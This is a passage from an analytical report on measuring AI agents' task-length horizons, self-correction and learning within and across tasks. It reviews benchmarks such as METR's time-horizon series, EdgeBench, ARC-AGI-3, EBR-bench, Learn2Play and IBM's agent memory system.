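A 12-hour horizon can make a model seem more capable of unsupervised work than it is. The model fails at about half of the tasks of that length, and few employers would accept that failure rate from a worker.

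The 50% figure can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks it always fails. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range around its horizon on the original task set. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose work resembles the first group would find the agent dependable, but it is hard to know in advance which group a new task belongs to.

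METR's 80% series addresses the objection more directly. Its horizons are much shorter (27 minutes for Opus 4.5), but METR finds that they have grown at a very similar rate to the 50% horizons. Witkin accepts this even in the highly critical essay *Against the METR graph*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though the Forecasting Research Institute puts Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

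If the 50% and 80% horizons keep growing at the same rate, models will reach a given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at four months per doubling. However, the two horizons do not rise together at every release. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, even though its 50% horizon set a record.

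METR's data are not enough to determine how long a task models can complete with 99% reliability, which many jobs would require. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to that level gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but METR's tasks provide little evidence at such short lengths. Measuring this horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could make the result unreliable.

#### Clean tasks and real work

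The larger doubt concerns the tasks. Witkin points out that software scores all of them, that none involves working with or against other agents, and that few penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource. He also thinks METR timed too few people, drawn from too narrow a group. METR acknowledges much of the first criticism. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when software scored it. Its times also reflect how long a task takes someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee may need far less time.

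Records of real research work give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, several months after METR measured at least 16 hours. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google.

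These figures are strong evidence that METR's hours are not equivalent to hours of ordinary work. They are weaker evidence about the pace of improvement, because the companies have published only a few months of data and each estimates task lengths in its own way. Naam argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks also grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If that slower growth continues, progress on clean tasks will become a steadily worse guide to progress on real ones.

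### Steady, accelerating or unreadable

One way to test the seven-month trend is to ask when it would have reached 16 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the horizon needs to triple:

| Doubling time | Date at which the horizon reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 196 days | October 2026 |
| 131 days | June 2026 |
| 89 days | April 2026 |

Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours when METR tested it in March. With the lower, corrected figure for Opus 4.5, all three dates would be later and the old trend would look even slower. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, likewise notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The early 2026 measurements are too noisy to show which of the faster rates is right, but together with the 2025 results they make a constant doubling time of seven months unlikely.

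The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in separate measurements on cybersecurity tasks. In late 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026 it found that the newest models were ahead of that trend. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, close to the four months implied by the recent rise in the ECI. Software can check the cyber tasks too, so this agreement does not resolve Witkin's objection.

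The horizon measurements therefore support the view that progress was faster from 2024 to early 2026 than in the years before. Within that period, growth may have been steady, with a doubling time of about four months, or it may still have been speeding up. From spring 2026, results on the original tasks can no longer distinguish either possibility from a slowdown.

Other evidence shows that models kept improving on long tasks, but not how fast. On MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code. By mid-2026 they could rebuild some that would take a person weeks. In November METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In the rest of the title, METR adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to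 measure".

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

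## Tests of learning within a single task

An agent will make mistakes on a long task, so its success depends partly on whether it can find and fix them as it works. Because the model's weights are frozen, it can make repairs only in its context or in the files it is working on. Such repair is the most short-lived version of statement C, that a released system improves through its own use. How well it works depends on whether the feedback comes from the model's own judgement alone, from a test or tool, or from a person.

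### Correction without feedback

Early chatbots often made their answers worse by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models a question, told them to look for problems in their answer, then asked the question again. The researchers repeated the review once.

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | After reviews that stop at a right answer |
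|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column uses a method from earlier, more optimistic studies, in which researchers compare each answer with the known solution and stop as soon as the model is right. The score cannot fall because the model never revises a correct answer. The third column is realistic because nobody has the solution outside a test.

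Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct. This matters most for models that are already accurate. If a model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, then repairs a fraction f of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of its right ones, its new accuracy is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f. A model that spoils 1% of its right answers must therefore repair 21% of its wrong ones to break even if it starts at 95.5% accuracy, but only about 0.5% if it starts at 35%.

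Reviews also take extra computation, which a developer could use in other ways. On school maths, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer and 88.2% with the most common of nine independent answers. When copies of the model debated each other, also producing nine answers, the score was 83.0%.

Newer models benefit more from a second look, mainly on problems where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5:

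| Test | Before review | After review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT) | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |

A SAT puzzle asks for a set of true and false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. Finding such a set can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Haiku corrected most of its wrong answers to these puzzles and kept all its right ones, as we would expect if it were really checking them. On the expert questions, it abandoned more than three-quarters of its right answers, so its review was closer to guessing again than to checking.

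The strongest model in the study, Gemini Pro, gained only 1.2 points on the expert questions and 3 on the puzzles, where it started at 97%. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves before giving their first answer. They did not compare reviewing answers with sampling more of them, so their results do not show that reviewing is the best use of the extra computation.

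### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "let me check" as they work through a problem. Most of these checks change nothing, even though they look like the model catching its own errors.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, analysed 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five maths tests. They found where each solution first reached an answer and examined the text that followed. More than 90% of the later passages kept the same answer, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

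This method misses errors that a model corrects before it reaches any answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined checks of intermediate steps and found that about 85 to 95% of them only confirmed the earlier result. At that rate, a solution with 20 checks would still contain one to three corrections, which could matter. But when the researchers cut short the checks that past experience suggested were unnecessary, the models used up to 20% fewer tokens and stayed about as accurate.

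Long written reasoning may help mainly during training. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on worked solutions with different amounts of rechecking, keeping the number of training tokens the same. The versions trained on the most rechecking scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections.

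A model that fails to correct an error may still have the knowledge to do so. For example, it might correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3 but leave the same mistake in its own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. With a drop of that size, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from about 28% of its own.

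Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of this gap. Tsui traces the gap to training data, because ordinary example conversations contain almost no corrections, while examples generated by reasoning models contain many. Planted errors may exaggerate the gap, though. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes but presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4 to 11%. Prompting a model to look again would therefore probably not be enough to correct most real mistakes.

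Other experiments are more encouraging. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without reasoning training can recover from errors inserted into their working. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) finds that training a model to check solutions makes it better at catching errors while it reasons, but that improvement comes from changing the model's weights, so it happens during training rather than during use.

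### Feedback from tests and tools

Programming agents can run their code and read the error messages as they fix it, but *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) describes the benefit of this feedback as limited. The paper counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of agents fixing software.

To find out whether feedback helps, researchers have to compare it with just trying again. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) uses a control in which the model gets the original request again, with no mention of the failure. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did worse when they saw their failed program than when they started afresh, because they tended to copy it. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods worked equally well. At every size, showing the model the test results had no measurable benefit beyond telling it that the attempt was wrong.

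In another experiment, feedback clearly beat plain retries, but perhaps not because it identified the error. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) gave small models up to five more attempts at 252 robot-control tasks they had failed. They recovered 85.3% of the failures with feedback and 68.3% with plain retries. Feedback written for a different kind of failure worked about as well, and so did a fixed template of advice. In a separate test, giving the models guidance starting with the first attempt led to a similar overall success rate at lower cost. An earlier study of self-correction by Huang and colleagues similarly found that better initial instructions outperformed the whole review process.

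These experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and seeing a failed program hurt performance less in the larger models tested. The results justify requiring a retry baseline, but they are weak evidence of how well the best agents can use test results.

### Feedback from a person

A person can give the model the right answer or explain its mistake, which a failed test usually cannot do. In the earlier example of the tax deadline, the user gave the new date and the assistant only had to use it. Correcting a chain of reasoning is harder, because the model has to work out how one change affects every later step.

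In *Feedback Friction* (2025), one model attempted a problem, a second model that knew the correct answer wrote feedback on the failure, and the first model tried again. Accurate feedback raised scores, and better feedback raised them further, but the models still scored lower than they would have if they had used it fully. The researchers tested the most obvious explanations for this shortfall and rejected them. Models probably gain less from feedback in ordinary conversations, because users are sometimes wrong.

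### EdgeBench and the curve of score against time

Most of these experiments allow a model only a few attempts, but *EdgeBench* (2026), from the research group ByteDance Seed, gives agents at least 12 hours per task. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. For the tasks with recorded times, human experts needed an average of 57 hours, and 320 hours for the longest.

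The agent works in an isolated environment, where it can write files and run its own tests. When it submits its work, a separate environment runs hidden tests and returns a score or other feedback. The benchmark's software also scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result. ByteDance Seed ran five models three times on each task and recorded the best score so far, which can never go down.

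| Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 27.1 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 29.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 31.0 |

All the agents improved quickly and then slowly. Opus 4.8 reached about three-quarters of its final score in the first two hours, and GPT-5.4 needed 12 hours to get to roughly the same point.

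ByteDance Seed describes the averages with a log-sigmoid curve, an S-shape when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half that ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. This is the same kind of curve that described RL training, with hours of work in place of computing power. Fitting it to Opus 4.8's scores at two, four and eight hours gives a ceiling of about 54 and a t_mid of about 50 minutes. The fitted curve gives 51.3 at 12 hours, which matches the measured score, and only 52.8 at 24 hours.

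The log-sigmoid curve fits extremely closely, with an average R² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect). This is less remarkable because an average of many lines that can only rise will nearly always be smooth. On single tasks, progress came in jumps separated by long plateaus. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid, and the researchers accept that they cannot choose between the curves from the data alone. They prefer the log-sigmoid because they can derive it from a model in which solving one part of a task helps to unlock neighbouring parts.

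The curve also predicted the second half of the runs from the first 6.5 hours, with typical errors below one point. But Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between hours 6 and 12, so even a forecast of no change would have been fairly close.

### Learning or longer search

A rising best score does not prove that an agent is learning, because the best score also tends to rise over repeated independent attempts. The shape of the curve does not settle the question either, because one of the rival curves, the one expected from such attempts, fitted almost as well.

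*EdgeBench* tests learning within a task directly, using Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. In one condition, the agent worked continuously for 12 hours. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, starting from scratch each time, and kept the best result. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. The learning gain, which is the score with accumulated experience minus the score without it, was 6.9 points.

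This is good evidence that the agent was doing more than guessing at random, but learning may not account for all of the 6.9 points, because the restarts also deleted unfinished work. An agent that needs five hours to write a large program will fail in every two-hour attempt, even if it has nothing to learn from feedback. A cleaner test would keep the files but remove the record of what the agent had tried and how it scored.

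One run shows how a system can use feedback. GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational wave from detector data, and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 in 12 hours. The biggest jump came after the scores for each part showed that its estimates of the two black holes' speed and separation were the main weakness. GPT-5.5 calibrated that part of its analysis, which raised the part's score from 64 to 89. Blind retries probably would not have found the weak part as efficiently.

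Much of the useful experience seems to fit in files. In a comparison on 14 tasks, the harness restarted GPT-5.5 with an empty context at least every two hours, but kept its files and a progress log with the feedback. The model scored 43.4 with restarts and 42.6 in the standard continuous session. Results for individual tasks varied widely, so the small difference means little, but losing the context clearly did not hurt performance much as long as the harness kept the log.

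On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a context of 1 million tokens than with 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. The gap narrowed as the history grew, which suggests that the benefit did not come mainly from remembering a long history.

### Whether learning speed doubles every three months

ByteDance Seed also claims that newer models learn faster. It chose 18 tasks on which all the models scored similarly on their first attempts, averaging about 7 points out of 100, and defined learning speed as the average number of points gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. That is a doubling about every 74 days over the 221 days between them. A line fitted to the two leading models at each date gave a doubling time of roughly three months.

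Choosing tasks with similar starting scores removes some of the advantage of prior knowledge. It does not separate learning from general ability, because stronger programmers would gain more points in two hours even if they were no better at using feedback. Better guesses could also explain why the newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. Running the older models with and without restarts would help separate learning from general ability, but the published restart test covers only Opus 4.8.

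The growth rate is also sensitive to small errors. A model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93, so an eightfold increase implies that GPT-5-Codex gained fewer than 12. An error of a point or two in that smaller gain would noticeably change the doubling time. The result is evidence that newer agents achieve more in two hours, but it is weaker evidence that their ability to learn doubles every three months.

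### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

Games with unknown rules make it harder to succeed through prior knowledge. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, a system plays turn-based games without instructions. It must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a solution. The score depends on both completing levels and the number of actions used, so a system that wastes actions gets less credit.

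When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the same standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% on a second harness that let it keep more of its earlier work.

The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that it can continue them. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on each:

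| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with its earlier work preserved than at the highest setting with notes alone. Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. This is probably because a model with only its notes has to reconstruct much of its reasoning at every turn and loses anything it did not write down. Provider Adapter changes both the stored reasoning and the handling of long conversations, so the results do not show which change mattered more.

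The standard score is fair for comparing companies because every model plays under the same conditions. The higher score is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember their reasoning between moves.

ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Astra, running with Provider Adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency, because it thought that even an AI that eventually succeeded would need much more exploration. It now finds that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works.

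This is stronger evidence of learning within a session than the EdgeBench curve, because the rules were new and Astra needed little experience to discover them. However, the number of actions doesn't measure computation, since a system can think for a very long time before each move. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. The games are also closed and predictable, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

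### What is lost when the session ends

Astra's weights did not change as it played the games. It kept notes on positions, rules and plans in its own compact shorthand, but unless the harness saves those notes, Astra has to work out the controls again when it starts a new session of the same game.

When an agent finishes a task, the product usually survives, but much of what the agent learned along the way is lost. In the gravitational-wave run, only 27 of GPT-5.5's 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Most of the other 197 showed which changes did not work. The final program contains little record of those failed changes, so an agent starting the same task without the log would probably try many of them again.

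## Tests of learning from one task to the next

An agent whose weights are frozen can still carry lessons from one task to the next in its own notes or an external memory. Comparing its thirtieth attempt with its first therefore directly tests statement C, that a released system improves through its own use.

### The control that a fair test needs

An agent's best score so far can rise even if the agent has learned nothing. Suppose an agent without memory plays a game repeatedly, scoring 4, 6 or 8 points with equal probability each time. Its average score stays at 6, but its best score so far averages 6 after one game, 6.9 after two and almost 8 after ten.

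The order of the tasks can also mislead. In this invented example, an agent works through 30 tasks, and the later ones happen to be easier:

| Tasks | Success without memory | Success with memory | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| 11–20 | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| 21–30 | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The success rate rises by 25 points with memory, but it would have risen by 20 without it. The learning gain excludes those 20 points by subtracting the success rate without memory from the rate with memory. Both runs must use the same model, tasks, harness and scoring rule. Comparing an agent's first game with the better of its last two would show 0.9 points of learning for the memoryless player above.

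It also matters whether the agent repeats one task or meets new ones, because it can succeed on a repeated task by remembering the answer. A new task requires it to apply what it learned from earlier ones.

### EBR-bench and thirty rounds of practice

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which agents repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it needs little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models have probably not memorised it. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign, takes an experienced human player two to four hours and offers 21 objectives.

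The agents had the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played 10 or 30 times, depending on the setting, and only the last 20% of playthroughs counted towards their score. Epoch AI told them this and encouraged them to take notes.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. They stayed far below the expert level of about 20 objectives, which was then based on a single experienced player. They probably did better in their first game than many beginners would, since Epoch AI guessed that new players would complete between 0 and 8 objectives.

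Poor tactics limited the agents' scores. Threats in the game cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert deals with nearby creatures and obstacles using few resources before pursuing an objective, but the agents often rushed ahead and lost cards.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
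| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The agents also explored very little. Players build a 24-card deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch AI sorted decks into 32 broad types and found that each model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice games, and sometimes in all of them. Newer models did not explore more than older ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the scored ones. Better notes could not have fixed this, because an agent that keeps playing the same deck gathers no evidence about the others.

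#### The strategy guide

A model might fail to improve because it writes poor notes or because it cannot use good ones. To separate these causes, Epoch AI gave the models all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With it, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the basic setting but remained well below the expert. Epoch AI considered the gain modest, given that the advice was close to an answer key.

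In late July it replaced the guide with a more detailed one that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, and this had a larger effect. The models could evidently use precise instructions better than general advice, so the results with the first guide had underestimated how much good notes could help. However, a model's success with an expert's instructions does not show that it could have worked them out from its own games.

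### The learning gain appears by October

The launch results came from only one to three runs per model and had no separate control. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's main page, describes a better design introduced on 27 July. In the main run, an agent plays eight practice games and two scored games. In the control, it plays only two games and knows it must score as well as possible from the start. Epoch AI counts the better of the two scored games in each case, so the benefit of having two chances cancels out.

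At first the learning gains were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting (about 24 points on a scale of 0 to 100), and other frontier models had gained two or three (10 to 14 points). The July conclusion that models do not get better with practice is out of date, although Epoch AI now normally runs each model only five times.

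Epoch AI also tried 18 playthroughs, but dropped them in September because the extra games had little effect and cost a lot. It made that decision before it reported Opus 5.5's gain, so Opus 5.5, the best learner, might still benefit from longer practice.

Software settings can affect an agent's score about as much as eight practice games. When an agent's history gets too long, the harness replaces older text with a summary. Summarising earlier, at 250,000 tokens, raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Learning gains therefore depend on the combination of model and harness.

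Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch AI hired, praised the game but criticised the learning test. It found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It recommended making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before compaction. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models can manage their notes and prepare for compaction without help. It accepts that the benchmark probably does not show the most that models could learn.

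Epoch AI also recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions for up to 60 hours each, and 13 stayed in the study. The best player completed all 21 objectives. Since GPT-6 Astra's release, frontier models have scored higher on average than the median person. Comparing how much people and models learn is harder, because nobody can erase a person's practice and test them again. Epoch AI instead compares each person's last two games with their first two. That may exaggerate human learning, since participants knew their early games did not count.

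#### The overpowered card

Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page of reports by one of the benchmark's creators. The card let it avoid much of the fatigue management and travel planning the benchmark was meant to test. The best human player also used this tactic, and Epoch AI considers it legitimate. But Epoch AI banned the card in September so that the benchmark wouldn't mostly measure whether a model could find one trick. Removing the card made no significant difference to several other leading models.

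Epoch AI's description of the benchmark leaves open whether Astra discovered the tactic through play. Agents can look up cards before their first game, so Astra may have recognised the card's power from reading it. A two-game run with the card allowed would help to show whether Astra learned from the eight earlier games or could get a perfect score without them. Earlier models had also used the card without exploiting it fully, so playing with it was not enough to teach them the tactic.

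### SpireClimb and the difference between generations and practice

SpireClimb, another Epoch AI benchmark, uses the card-based video game Slay the Spire and its sequel. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that frontier models, which could barely beat the original game months earlier, won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

This is rapid progress, but it comes from comparing successive models, so it is evidence for statement A, about rising frontier capability, and not statement C. Suppose an older model scores 5 in both its first and tenth games, while a newer one scores 11 in its first and 13 in its tenth. The newer model scores 8 points higher in the tenth game, but it gained only 2 of those points by practising.

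The early EBR-bench results followed this pattern. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored somewhat higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started from a higher level.

### New games with hidden rules

Models learned much more in a set of 20 short text games. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) invented the games for *Learn2Play Bench* so that no model could know them from training, and made some rules contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The software lists the available actions, describes what each one does and gives a score at the end. Agents play the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each.

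Li and colleagues tested several ways of carrying experience into the next game, including a control that carried over nothing. The table gives average scores, with the learning gain over the control in brackets. Scores are normalised and give more weight to the hardest games.

| Method | What it carries over | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Full history | Complete record of earlier games | 48.0 (+16.1) | 48.2 (+11.6) |
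| EvoTest | Revised instructions and a helper program | 48.0 (+16.1) | 51.3 (+14.7) |
| Reflexion | Short lessons from each game | 40.4 (+8.5) | 48.8 (+12.2) |
| ReasoningBank | General reasoning lessons | 40.1 (+8.2) | 45.3 (+8.7) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Steps from successful games | 37.0 (+5.1) | 37.8 (+1.2) |

These averages include the first game, before the agent has any experience, so the gain in later games is probably larger.

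EvoTest shows why researchers should also look at how scores change over time. With Kimi K3, it beat the control by 16.1 points, but its score rose by only 1.8 points from the first few games to the last few. It may have learned almost everything very quickly, or its extra software may have helped regardless of experience. Running EvoTest with its stored experience erased before each game would distinguish these explanations.

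Li and colleagues also tested 11 models in OpenCode, a general-purpose harness for programming agents. Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, and improved by 23.0 points from the first games to the last. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged only 51.1 but improved more, by 25.2 points. The OpenCode test had no memoryless control, but in the separate control runs, Kimi K3's score changed by 0.3 points and Opus 5's fell by 5.1, so most of the rise in OpenCode probably came from learning.

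The harness made a large difference here too. Opus 5 averaged 53.8 in OpenCode and 62.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, where it also improved more with practice.

#### Where the lessons failed

A system that stores lessons instead of its full history can lose the evidence needed to correct them. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, EvoTest responded to one failed combination by adding a rule against many untested ones, including one that would have worked. A full history would have shown that the rule was based on a single failure. With Opus 5, however, both EvoTest and Reflexion had higher averages than keeping the full history did.

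Knowing a rule was also not always enough. In a game about an inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were safe for which guests, then filled them in an order that left a later guest with nowhere to stay. It planned ahead in the next game.

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change from one episode to the next while the underlying rules stay the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when nothing changed, but by only 2.2 when these details did. Opus 5's gain fell much less, from 4.1 to 3.5. Weaker learners sometimes chose the menu position that had worked before, even though the menu had changed.

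The best human players reached a peak score of 84.3, higher than any agent's. This comparison favours people, because it takes the best of 21 to 30 students in each game, while each agent's figure is an average over three trials. The best humans' average score over all their games was 53.5, below Opus 5.5's. After a worse game, the top three people reached a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. People varied their strategies more, while agents tended to repeat what had already worked.

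### Small gains on streams of ordinary tasks

Memory helped far less when each task was new and nobody told the agent whether it had succeeded. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory methods with three models on 50 tasks from each of six existing benchmarks, which covered areas such as software repair, web research and customer service. The agents had to judge their own work, using clues such as whether their code ran.

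| Model | Success without memory | Average change with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8% | −0.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9% | +1.2 points |

The average gain overall was about one point, or three tasks out of 300. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than its memoryless baseline in 14 of 15 combinations of method and task order. But all 15 comparisons share one baseline, so if that baseline scored low by chance, every method would look better.

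In some tests, memory clearly made performance worse. With a method called ACE, which adds lessons directly to the agent's instructions, Opus 4.7 solved 93% of the customer-service tasks when it worked on that benchmark alone. When Yan and colleagues mixed tasks from all six benchmarks, it solved 72%, below the 80% it achieved without memory. Lessons from one kind of task probably interfered with performance on another. Methods that retrieved only the notes relevant to the current task generally performed better on the mixed tasks.

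Yan and colleagues suggest that weaker models gain less because they produce fewer successes to learn from. That may be true when an agent has to grade its own work, but results from IBM show that a weak model can gain a lot if it is reliably told whether it succeeded.

### Reports from systems in use

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM built for its CUGA assistant and its watsonx Orchestrate platform. After each practice task, the model writes one to three short lessons, and an outside evaluator judges whether the task succeeded. The software then merges lessons with the same meaning into guidelines. The model later receives either all of these guidelines or a selection.

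The system was tested on AppWorld, a set of simulated email, payment, shopping and other apps. The practice tasks were separate from the 168 test tasks, so a model could not succeed by remembering an answer from practice.

| Model | Without guidelines | With all guidelines | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 2.9 points |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 9.5 points |
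| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 11.3 points |

The best amount of memory varied by model. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with all 191 of its guidelines, and condensing them to 12 rules reduced its gain from 9.5 points to 2.9. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did better with about 29 selected guidelines than with all 199, reaching 55.4%. That figure is somewhat inflated because Jayaram and colleagues compared the options on the test tasks themselves. The gains in the table don't have this problem because the researchers had decided in advance to test the full set.

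Results varied considerably from run to run, even though Jayaram and colleagues used settings meant to make runs repeatable. In identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse, although the total number of successes barely changed. The researchers therefore treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, which makes GPT-5.5's gain borderline.

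A lesson that recurs across many practice runs can also be wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 had learned from many such runs to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously passed. The system counted how often a lesson recurred but did not check whether it was correct, and a person had to fix the rule. Jayaram and colleagues would not run this kind of memory unattended without a way to detect wrong or outdated lessons.

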